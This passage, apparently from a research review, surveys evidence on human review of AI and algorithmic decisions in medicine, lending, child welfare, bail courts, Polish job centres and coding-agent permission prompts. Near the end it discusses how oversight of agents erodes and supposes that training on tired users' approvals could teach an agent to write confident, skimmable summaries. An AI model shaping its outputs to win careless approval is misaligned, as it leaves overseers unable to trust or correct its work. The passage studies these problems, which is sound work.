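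Reviewers may also follow unfair advice because they feel less responsible for the outcome. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people don't necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they treat it as an authority that bears the responsibility. A clerk who doubts the model may still let an unfair refusal stand because she would feel more responsible for overriding the model than for following it.

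### The pooled experiments

Results differ so much between experiments that they can seem to depend on the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. For each result, it compared the performance of people and AI together with that of people alone and AI alone.

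People working with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. For example, if a clerk alone gets 70% of decisions right, the model alone gets 80%, and the two together get 77%, the clerk does better with the model, but the model would do better without the clerk. A company that sells the software to clerks can truthfully advertise the improvement over clerks alone, but someone deciding whether to require a clerk needs to know how the two together compare with the model alone.

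The average includes cases where people were better than the AI, and in those cases combining them tended to improve on both. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make its results worse. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images. The JRC experiment fits this pattern, since its models outperformed the professionals, who then discarded most of the advantage. We would also expect this pattern from the formula for when review helps.

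Other researchers sometimes get this result backwards. Vinas and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone, which was true only in some conditions. Their better point is that the AI usually had a low error rate in experiments that do find such gains, so we can learn little from them about how people cope with a bad system.

The experiments in the meta-analysis predate nearly all of today's models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), a separate review, covers newer work on doctors and chatbots. If the pattern in the older experiments still holds, better models will have made routine review less useful for accuracy in many tasks, except where reviewers have improved too or know things the model doesn't. The pattern may not hold, because language models can explain their advice and answer questions, which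 most older systems couldn't. The meta-analysis pooled measures of performance, so it can't show whether reviewers make decisions fairer.

### Rare errors and real consequences

In the diagnosis trial, half the recommendations were wrong for one group of doctors, and in the drug experiments the labels were wrong throughout. A hospital wouldn't knowingly keep a system that was wrong that often. If a model is wrong about one file in 50 and a clerk reads 40 files a day, she would see no errors on some days, and after a few months she might stop expecting them. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes, and miss the few it does make. A session with six cases can't reproduce this, so it may make reviewers look better than they would be at work.

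Low stakes could have the opposite effect. A banker in the JRC experiment who followed the discriminatory AI would have gained about ten points on average, worth €0.43. A real banker who approves a bad loan may have to explain it to her manager, so she might read the file more carefully, or she might agree with the model more often because that seems safer. The interviews suggest that what employers want strongly influences such decisions, and the experiment had no employer. The researchers also removed anyone who failed questions testing whether they understood the task, which in the banking half meant 558 of the 1,512 people who started.

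The experiments also withheld much of the information a human reviewer might use. The doctors in the drug experiments saw only a label. The JRC's researchers wanted a fair comparison, so they showed the professionals the same few characteristics that the AI saw, and several interviewees complained about this. One wanted a CV, and another wanted to know whether the applicant was married and in what sort of housing they lived. Some of those questions would invite new prejudices. But a clerk at a real bank can phone the woman with one default on her record and learn that her employer had stopped paying wages. None of these experiments measured how often a reviewer would make that call.

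## Experiments on making human review work better

Reviewers can miss errors because they lack information, time, attention or a reason to care, and each problem needs a different remedy. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that someone must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- *Causal power.* She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
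- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about the case, the system and the likely effects of intervening. Her knowledge needn't be perfect.
- *Self-control.* She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the job. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the person watching fails this condition through no fault of her own.
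- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the power to override to cause harm.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with the power to affect an outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, and self-control is morally responsible for that outcome. They therefore define effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. People's sense of their own responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than those who had one.

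The conditions are a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing a problem than for showing that oversight is adequate. For example, a clerk who has two minutes per file lacks epistemic access, and a bonus for approving fewer overrides wouldn't give her that access.

### From noticing to acting

*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then watches what happens. Its main example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed, judges that this endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and corrects the report.

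Other people go through the same steps more slowly. A clinical safety officer follows the tool's errors across many patients, a committee may restrict it to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead may suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. The framework calls this systemic oversight, and calls the radiologist's role real-time oversight. A hospital needs both, because a tool that is slowly getting worse may seem to work normally on any one scan.

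Monitoring can fail because the relevant information is unavailable, unnoticed or misread. Intervention can fail because the person lacks the authority or skill, or because no practical action is available. The researchers turned these points into a template and tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. Finding this risk on paper is useful, but the exercise didn't measure whether the template reduces errors.

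### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A machine's answer can act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. A judge who sees a high risk score first may pay more attention to facts that fit it. One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a view before they see the answer. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

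Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested the remedy with a malfunctioning AI system in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). In their trial, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, who work under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

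The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They edited its verdicts so that it got nine of the first ten recordings right, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. With those last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard each recording. The others listened and classified the recording first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

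Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided answers of people who judged first did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings or tiredness can't explain much of the fall in their final answers. They often started with the right answer and then changed it. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to its verdict went from right to wrong.

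Judging first did not help. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole session, and in the last block those who had judged first did worse, at 52% against 65%. That last gap could be chance, so it doesn't show that the technique backfired, although the groups' scores did change in significantly different ways over the session. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −2 to 27 points.

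Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so, and ten of those 18 had seen the AI's verdict first.

The early decline was hard to spot. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she would disagree on two or three recordings out of ten, and with one that is right 60% of the time, on four or five. But with an AI that is always wrong, she would disagree on eight out of ten, and would then have to decide whether she or the AI was wrong.

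Many participants seem to have blamed themselves. By the third block, those who judged first had become less confident in their unaided answers, although the answers were no worse. Trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

The trial has limits. The AI failed much faster than most real systems would, the blocks came in the same order for everyone, and nobody could examine a patient. The mismatched pictures also make the last block's results harder to interpret, though the unaided answers in that block did not get much worse with the same pictures.

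The first judgements might have been more useful to someone else, such as a hospital safety officer. If the hospital's doctors were like the one in the example, an officer who compared their first answers with the AI's verdicts would see disagreement rise from about 26% to 80%. With 24 doctors and ten recordings each, even the first drop in reliability would be easy to see in the combined results.

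### When the order of advice matters

Other researchers have found that order does matter. In a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which doctors deferred more to the AI's answer when they saw it first. According to Columbia DBMI, members of the public did too, and the effect in physicians was particularly strong when the answer came with an explanation. Even so, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the advice was bad. Medical students given the same task deferred more to wrong advice.

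Seeing the AI's analysis first can also improve decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US clinicians work through written cases using GPT-4, now an old model, with special instructions. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they consulted the AI after answering and 85% if they saw its analysis first. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

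The AI scored 87% on its own, so following it was usually a good idea. The clinicians who answered first may also have received a less independent opinion, because they pasted their own answers into the program. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. A hospital could prevent this by having the AI record its answer before it receives the clinician's.

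These results are easier to reconcile if the order of judging and seeing the AI's answer mainly affects how much reviewers defer to the AI. Deferring more helps when the AI is better than the reviewer and hurts when it is worse, so judging first should have helped with the failing heart-sound AI. It didn't, which suggests that reviewers also need enough confidence to keep their first answer. Participants in that trial rated their own skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 on average. Xu's experienced physicians may have been more confident in their judgments about rashes.

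### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer by giving her something to check. If the stated reason for refusing an applicant is a default in March, she can look at the records for that month. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a modest benefit among 76 dermatologists, whose accuracy averaged 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether explanations helped the dermatologists catch its mistakes.

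In Xu's study of members of the public, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, explanations improve overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. That could justify including them in a consumer app. But a reviewer is there for the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases where explanations made people less accurate.

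Physicians in the same study did not show this harm, perhaps because they could compare the explanation with what they already knew. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, similarly concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. The bank should therefore prefer explanations that cite a line in the file over a fluent paragraph about the applicant's "overall risk profile".

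### A traffic light for doubtful advice

The bank could instead tell clerks which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on 72 doctors with training in AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

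The treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which resembled a warning label. The group also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Doctors who got these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. In the group's earlier trial, partly wrong advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points compared with error-free advice, so the nudges may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the newer trial used a different model and had no group that received error-free advice.

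This is the most encouraging result among these remedies, and the closest evidence on the yellow flag that Sargeant and colleagues propose for uncertain loan predictions. But it comes from a single trial, which Qazi and colleagues posted as a preprint in June 2026. The doctors got both nudges together, so nobody can tell which one worked.

The three other models may easily recognise mistakes that the researchers inserted into ChatGPT's answers, but be much worse at recognising mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, since models trained on similar text could make the same ones. The light would then be green despite the mistake, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it might check less carefully than one who had no light. Before buying such a system, a hospital should test it on errors that the model really made.

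### Warnings and training

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which people selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants received only general information, some were told that the system could make errors, and some were reminded that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors made people check more thoroughly, but the reminder about responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

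Warning the JRC's recruiters and bankers that their AI used gender and nationality had no such effect. One likely reason is that reviewers can check the file for factual errors but have nothing to look up to detect bias when comparing two applicants. A useful warning would therefore specify what to check, such as whether a default belongs to the right customer.

Kupfer and colleagues had expected the reminder about responsibility to work. Sterz and colleagues explain that accountability may make reviewers more attentive, but if reviewers have to file a report after every override, they may let a bad output stand to avoid having to justify themselves. The bank could ask for a short reason for a sample of all decisions, including approvals of the model's advice, so that agreeing isn't the easier option.

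Training can improve a reviewer's knowledge, attention and understanding of the job. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors after seeing some in training. General instruction may not be enough, since the doctors in the earlier trial followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of AI training.

Long experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

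Experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial, though with only 11 experienced doctors, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

### Planted errors

Planting errors could help reviewers stay vigilant when a model is rarely wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe the loss of vigilance as "learned carelessness". A bank clerk who reads 40 files a day from a model that gets one in 50 wrong will come across about four errors in a five-day week. If the bank plants one more each day, she will come across about nine. She also finds out soon afterwards whether she caught the planted ones.

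In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) argues that a review step nobody has tested is only a formality. He recommends planted errors, which are also on the EDPS's checklist, and thresholds at which the machine must defer.

Planting false outputs is a good way to measure how well people review, and the trials by Schlicker, Qazi and Dratsch all did this. None of them tested whether regular planting keeps people attentive for months. It might instead make clerks quicker to override the AI. To find out, the bank could plant an error every day for half of its clerks and one a month for the rest, then give everyone the same test files after three months.

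### What better review costs

Each remedy takes some of the reviewer's time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the clinician did. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15% more time per case, once the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions. At that rate, a clerk who now reads 40 files a day would read 35, so the bank would have to hire more clerks or make applicants wait.

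Closer review also demands more concentration. Healthcare interviewees in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about having to cross-check every area an AI highlights on a chest X-ray. Some preferred to reverse the roles, with clinicians reading the scans and the AI checking for anything they missed. This makes sense where an AI checks more reliably than a person, although the clinician then has to judge whether each alert is correct.

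Reviewers' rejection of good advice is the least visible problem. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the participants who used it were right only 81% of the time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. Making people commit to a first impression could make this worse. But Schlicker and colleagues point out that regular independent judgements may help preserve diagnostic skill, a benefit that a one-hour experiment can't measure.

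Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people alone. The heart-sound participants failed the first standard while the AI performed well and the second after the AI deteriorated. An employer should choose its standard before testing so that it can't pick one afterwards because its reviewers met it.

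The law professor Nicholson Price wants medical AI to depend less on clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants developers to test it with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples after it reaches the market. He told Michigan Law that where clinicians stay involved, somebody should monitor how well they and the AI perform together over time.

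### Testing one checkpoint

Suppose every refusal that the bank's model recommends needs a clerk's approval. The bank wants to know whether this review does any good, and whether it would do more if clerks judged each file before seeing the recommendation. It has 20 clerks, who each review 40 recommended refusals a day. A test could run for 20 working days, as follows:

1. *Set the standard.* The bank decides that a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as an unpaid loan. It also decides that clerks' rates of correcting errors must not differ by more than 15 percentage points between applicants from different backgrounds.
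2. *Find files with known answers.* Real refusals are no use, because their right answers stay unknown. The bank therefore takes old loans that it only just granted and marks them all "refuse". Those that customers repaid become planted errors, and those that ended in default become correct refusals. It adds some unmistakable errors, such as another customer's default.
3. *Make two versions of each planted error.* They are identical except that the applicant's name and place of birth suggest different backgrounds. A computer assigns the versions to clerks at random, so that neither group gets the easier files.
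4. *Plant the files.* Each clerk gets one planted error and one known correct refusal a day. The bank tells clerks that it is doing this but not which files it has planted, and promises not to discipline anyone over the results. The software sends no letters about these files.
5. *Compare the two procedures.* Each clerk works for ten days in the usual way and ten days judging first, in random order.

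Each procedure then has 200 planted errors, half from each background, and 200 correct refusals. The results might look like this:

| Invented results | Usual review | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, familiar background | 70 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Errors corrected, unfamiliar background | 40 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 6 of 200 | 14 of 200 |
| Average time per file | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |

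Judging first corrects more wrongful refusals than usual review, but it also leads clerks to overturn more correct ones. If 5% of the model's real refusals are wrong, then in every 1,000 refusals, usual review corrects about 28 errors and creates about 29 bad loans, while judging first corrects about 33 errors and creates about 67 bad loans. If each corrected error counts three times as much as a bad loan, the net benefit is 54 for usual review and 31 for judging first.

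With these results, judging first ranks higher if the model is wrong about more than roughly 12% of the people it refuses. The bank can't learn that percentage from the planted files, so it would also need to make trial loans to a random sample of refused applicants.

Usual review also fails the bank's fairness standard, with a 30-point gap between the two backgrounds, while judging first narrowly passes with a 14-point gap. But each gap is uncertain by at least 13 points in either direction, and the difference in overturned refusals could also be due to chance, so the bank should run the test for longer before it changes the procedure permanently. It should also look at the files from unfamiliar backgrounds that clerks got wrong. If most of those mistakes involve foreign payslips, teaching the clerks to read them may narrow the gap without adding a minute to every file.

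## Studies of human review in working systems

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault introduced errors into real child protection cases. A child protection agency can't introduce such errors deliberately to see whether its staff notice them.

Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care or to be the subject of another call. It displays a score from 1 to 20. If any child in the family has a foster-care score of 18 or higher, a "mandatory" label appears, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

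The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete family histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. The study excluded cases that the law required staff to investigate, which left 11,802 referrals.

Staff used the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it was introduced, but among families that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also departed from the tool when its score was wrong. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others.

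Staff coped less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the families labelled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake. Some of the mislabelled families may have needed investigating for other reasons, but the wrong label probably led staff to investigate some that didn't.

Staff could make up for the fault without noticing it, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. Someone who relied mainly on those sources would have investigated a family whose score was too low without suspecting an error. The study is therefore better evidence that reviewers should have their own source of information than that they can detect a malfunction, which few participants in the heart-sound trial did.

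The study's main weakness is that its "right" score is the tool's own estimate, not a measure of the danger the child was in. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly checked this estimate against caseworkers' decisions. In the 11 to 15 band, caseworkers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with underrated scores, compared with 15% of the others. But the same family history that raises the score may have influenced the caseworkers.

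### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that the hotline staff's decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's would have been. The county then sent the researchers better data, in which the same child was less likely to be recorded as several children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations for 35,697 children referred between August 2016 and May 2018 in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The last row of the table is a comparison based on their data that they don't make themselves.

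| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

With staff involved, the gap was 10.8 points narrower than it would have been if the county had automatically investigated every high score. But it was almost the same as before the county introduced the tool, so staff kept the tool from widening the gap and did little to reduce it.

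The comparison also depends on a hypothetical policy, because the county never let the tool decide alone. Investigating every high score would have meant visiting 58% of the children, considerably more than staff chose to visit. With the stricter threshold in the last row, the gap shrinks in percentage points but grows in proportion, because Black children would be 56% more likely than white children to be investigated, up from 36%. The staff's decisions were more equal on both measures.

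The new data reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children, and staff with the tool did so for 46.5%. In the new analysis, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They had doubts about the measure anyway, because an investigation can lead to the foster placement that the tool predicts, and because staff are trying to predict something else.

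A field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), found that a score can also make staff fairer. When workers could see the score, racial disparities fell in investigations of children with low scores. One proposed explanation is that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This is compatible with the Allegheny result, because workers and scores can be most biased in different cases.

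Both Allegheny studies cover the first version of the tool, which the county replaced in late 2018. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining concerns that the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities, a question neither study addressed.

### Judges with and without a score

Courts have produced stronger evidence because researchers could randomise when judges saw a risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, describes one such study, in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in criminal justice.

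After an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a promise to return to court or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The researchers had the recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

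| | Judge didn't see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge released the person when the recommendation was bail | 57% | 48% |
| Judge demanded bail when the recommendation was release | 15% | 11% |

Judges would have made the recommended decision in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation. A court that recorded only the right-hand column might report that judges follow the recommendation three times out of four, which would overstate the recommendation's influence. Any bank that measures its clerks' reliance on a model by how often they agree with it has the same problem.

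A court can't see how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, and random assignment partly solves it. Suppose about 700 people in each half of the trial would have behaved well if released. Nobody knows the true number, but random assignment makes it roughly equal in the two halves, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on it. If the judge releases 560 of these people without the recommendation and 580 with it, the recommendation has spared 20 people needless bail.

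Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. The judge's overall error rate stayed about the same, as did needless bail and mistaken releases. The researchers found no clear benefit for white or non-white people, or for men or women.

Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse in one respect, because it would have imposed needless bail more often, especially on people who weren't white. This is probably partly because of where officials set the threshold. The formula recommended bail in 36% of cases and the judge demanded it in 25%, so even a score that ranked people well would have looked harsh. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

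The data are interim and come from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. The same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, so what the judge learned from cases with it could have affected decisions in the others and hidden a difference. Only about 5% of the people, roughly 95 cases, went on to commit a new violent crime, so the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement in that outcome. The analysis also leaves out other conditions of release, such as monitoring and drug tests.

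### Good overrides and bad ones

An average can hide large differences between judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in one US city, using data starting in October 2016. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

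The sample had 62 judges, so the successful group was only about six people. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes how the two groups differed. Both used information that the algorithm didn't have, but only the successful judges picked out the useful part. They were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people who lived in another state, although living out of state did little to predict misconduct.

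Angelova and colleagues couldn't see how jailed defendants would have behaved either. They relied on the courts having assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, which makes the judges comparable but is weaker than an experiment designed for the purpose. Their result doesn't conflict with the Dane County result, because they studied only overrides, in a different court with a different algorithm.

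If the finding holds elsewhere, courts and banks should be more careful about who may override a system. A bank could compare its clerks' overrides with later repayments and give more discretion to the clerks who do well. The comparison would also give clerks the feedback that participants in the JRC experiment wanted. But a clerk makes few overrides in a year, so some would look skilled through luck alone.

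Judges sometimes override a risk tool for reasons other than accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that Virginia introduced to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges changed their sentences in response but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the defendant's age was one of the characteristics that predicted leniency. Young people reoffend more often, but a judge may also consider them less to blame, and weighing blame against risk is a moral choice that the tool can't settle.

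Race also predicted departures in Virginia, and Black defendants received longer sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Human discretion seems to have added to inequality in these courts, although it made decisions more equal than the tool alone in Allegheny County. The Virginia evidence is weaker because it doesn't come from a randomized trial and because a defendant's race may be correlated with facts missing from the data.

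Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a larger effect in a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released person commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed official advice. The clerk whose overrides go on her record has the same incentive to follow recommendations, but it leads her to refuse loans.

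Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. One meta-analysis they cite, of 22 observational studies, found an odds ratio of 0.63 for imprisonment. If half of defendants would be jailed without the scores, that ratio implies that about 39% would be jailed with them, which isn't a small change. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the figure deserves little weight.

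Simulations had predicted much larger benefits. One that the review describes assumed that courts would follow an algorithm's advice on which defendants to release. It estimated that this could have cut crime, mostly failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

The review also finds no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but it may not apply to people with less independence than a judge.

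### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Counsellors in Poland's job centres had much less independence. In 2014 the government introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on their answers to questions about their prospects and their readiness to work. The profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the program rated hardest to place in work, had access to few of the usual schemes. A counsellor asked the questions, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile.

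Counsellors overrode the profile in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the system. Critics blamed lack of time, fear of what supervisors would think and the belief that a computer must be objective. The figure doesn't show how many profiles were wrong, because nobody had a correct profile to compare them with. It may also understate the counsellors' influence, because a counsellor who disagreed with a profile could have recorded one of the answers differently, which the statistics would not have counted as an override.

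Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a government regulation, instead of an act of parliament, specified what data it collected. The government abolished profiling the following year. The courts therefore never decided whether a review that changed so little was enough.

### Approving an agent's actions

A job counsellor reviews one profile per person, but someone who uses an AI agent to write software may get dozens of requests in a session for permission to edit a file, run a command or install a program. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

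The 93% approval rate is ambiguous, like any other low override rate. If nearly all the requests were harmless, users may have refused too many. The useful figure would be the share of harmful requests that users refused, which can't be calculated from the approval rate alone.

As they gain experience, many users of AI agents seem to move from approving each action (being in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (being on the loop). In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

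That could be a sensible use of their attention, or it could mean that they miss errors that aren't obvious. The data don't show which is true. They come from the company that sells the product, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more, or given it easier tasks, from the beginning. Users may also interrupt simply because they changed their minds.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, take the pessimistic view. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, in three ways:

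- *Volume.* An agent produces plans, commands, messages and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. The user has to follow all this while also trying to get her own work done.
- *Approval fatigue.* After many harmless requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.
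- *Loss of skill.* People who delegate a task get less practice at it, and gradually become worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Companies may use approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could teach the agent to write more of them, which would make careless approval even easier. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in a working product, but it is plausible because training on human preferences would reward the agent for careless approvals as well as careful ones.

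### The irony of automation

The argument about skill is much older than AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", mainly in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Much of the time the operator only has to watch, which people do badly for long periods. When something unusual happens, the operator has to take over a process they no longer control every day and whose current state they may not know. Better automation makes these moments rarer, so the operator has had less practice when one occurs.

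Bainbridge also observed that early automated plants could depend on operators who had learned the work by hand, but that their successors wouldn't have this experience. The same advantage may explain the good result in the Allegheny study. The hotline staff had screened calls for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would correct its errors equally well. A county could find out by comparing the two groups the next time the tool shows wrong scores, but only if it recorded both the displayed and the correct scores.

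The irony doesn't apply equally to every reviewer. A clerk who checks 40 files a day keeps some of her skill through practice, even if the model influences her. A manager who looks at one refused application a month is more likely to lose that skill.

### Evidence that people lose skills

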